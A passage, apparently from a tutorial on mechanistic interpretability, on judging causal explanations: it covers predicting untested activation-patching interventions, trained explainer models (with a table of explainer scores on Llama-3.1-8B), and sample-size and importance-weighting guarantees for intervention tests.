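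These criteria come in degrees and can conflict. One direction might work after more nouns than another but also shift the tense slightly, and the choice between them then depends on what the explanation is for. The criteria also don't always pick out a single explanation, because two identical pathways are equally stable, specific and proportional. And they can't replace the checks for misleading interventions. The map that made food and entertainment nouns control a sentiment judgment was fairly stable, since it worked on new nouns, but it relied on a connection the model doesn't normally make.

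### Predicting interventions nobody has run

A stricter test is to predict the results of interventions that were not used to build the explanation. If the direction encodes the subject's number, swapping it should also change "has" to "have" but barely affect "must", which has no separate plural form. Neither prediction follows from a record of which swaps turned "is" into "are". The new interventions should be of a different kind from the old ones, because a misleading map can also succeed on new examples of the effect it was trained to produce.

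In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) train language models to make such predictions. The researchers patch an activation from "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of" and record what the model then writes. A second model, the explainer, receives a description of the patch, along with the activation itself as an extra token. It learns to predict whether the output changes and what it becomes. They report that a copy of the patched model generally makes a better explainer than a different model, even a more capable one. They call this advantage privileged access.

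Results on a related task, describing in words what an activation responds to, suggest where the advantage comes from. The table gives each explainer's score on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The score is 100 times the correlation between the real activation pattern and the pattern predicted from the explainer's description.

| Explainer | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.3 |
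| Qwen3-8B | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned beforehand | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations not aligned beforehand | 12.6 |

A closely related model did as well as the model itself, and aligning the larger model's activations beforehand nearly tripled its score. Access to activations in a familiar format therefore seems to matter more than being the same model.

Li and colleagues averaged an activation over a quarter of the model's layers and patched that average into each of those layers to get enough cases where the output changed. An ordinary run is unlikely to have the same vector at all of those layers, so the explainer may partly be learning how the model responds to off-distribution states.

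Even perfect predictions would not be an explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an account that gives the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's. An explainer that correctly predicts the change from "France" to "Italy" may give no intermediate steps. For a single patch, running the patch is also safer because it gives the exact result. Trained explainers would be more useful if they could predict which of many untested interventions deserve a closer look.

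However a researcher makes the predictions, their accuracy is an average over some set of tests. Asiaee's method makes that set explicit. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ the distribution of interventions and $Y$ a score between 0 and 1, the quantity to estimate is

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X, I) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,].$$

Changing either distribution changes the claim. For example, an explanation might score well when each variable has a 10% chance of being swapped but badly when the chance is 50%.

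If the number of tests is fixed in advance, 738 tests are enough to estimate $\theta$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence for any network. That calculation is invalid if researchers check the results as they come in and stop when the results look good, as they often do. Asiaee's simplest correction allows checking after every test, but it widens the margin after 738 tests to about 0.11. A version that uses low variation in the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in his experiments.

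The method also lets researchers run more of their tests where they expect an explanation to fail. Suppose an explanation fails on one type of intervention, which makes up 10% of $\Pi$, and succeeds on everything else, so its true score is 0.9. If half of the tests are of the failing type, the unweighted average is 0.5. Asiaee weights each test by its type's share of $\Pi$ divided by that type's share of the sample, which gives the successful tests a weight of $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$. The weighted average is then $0.5 \times 1.8 = 0.9$, which matches the true score.

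The resulting guarantee applies only to the declared distributions. A researcher who tests only pairs like "The key" and "The keys" could certify a score of 0.99 without learning whether the explanation works for "The key to the cabinets".
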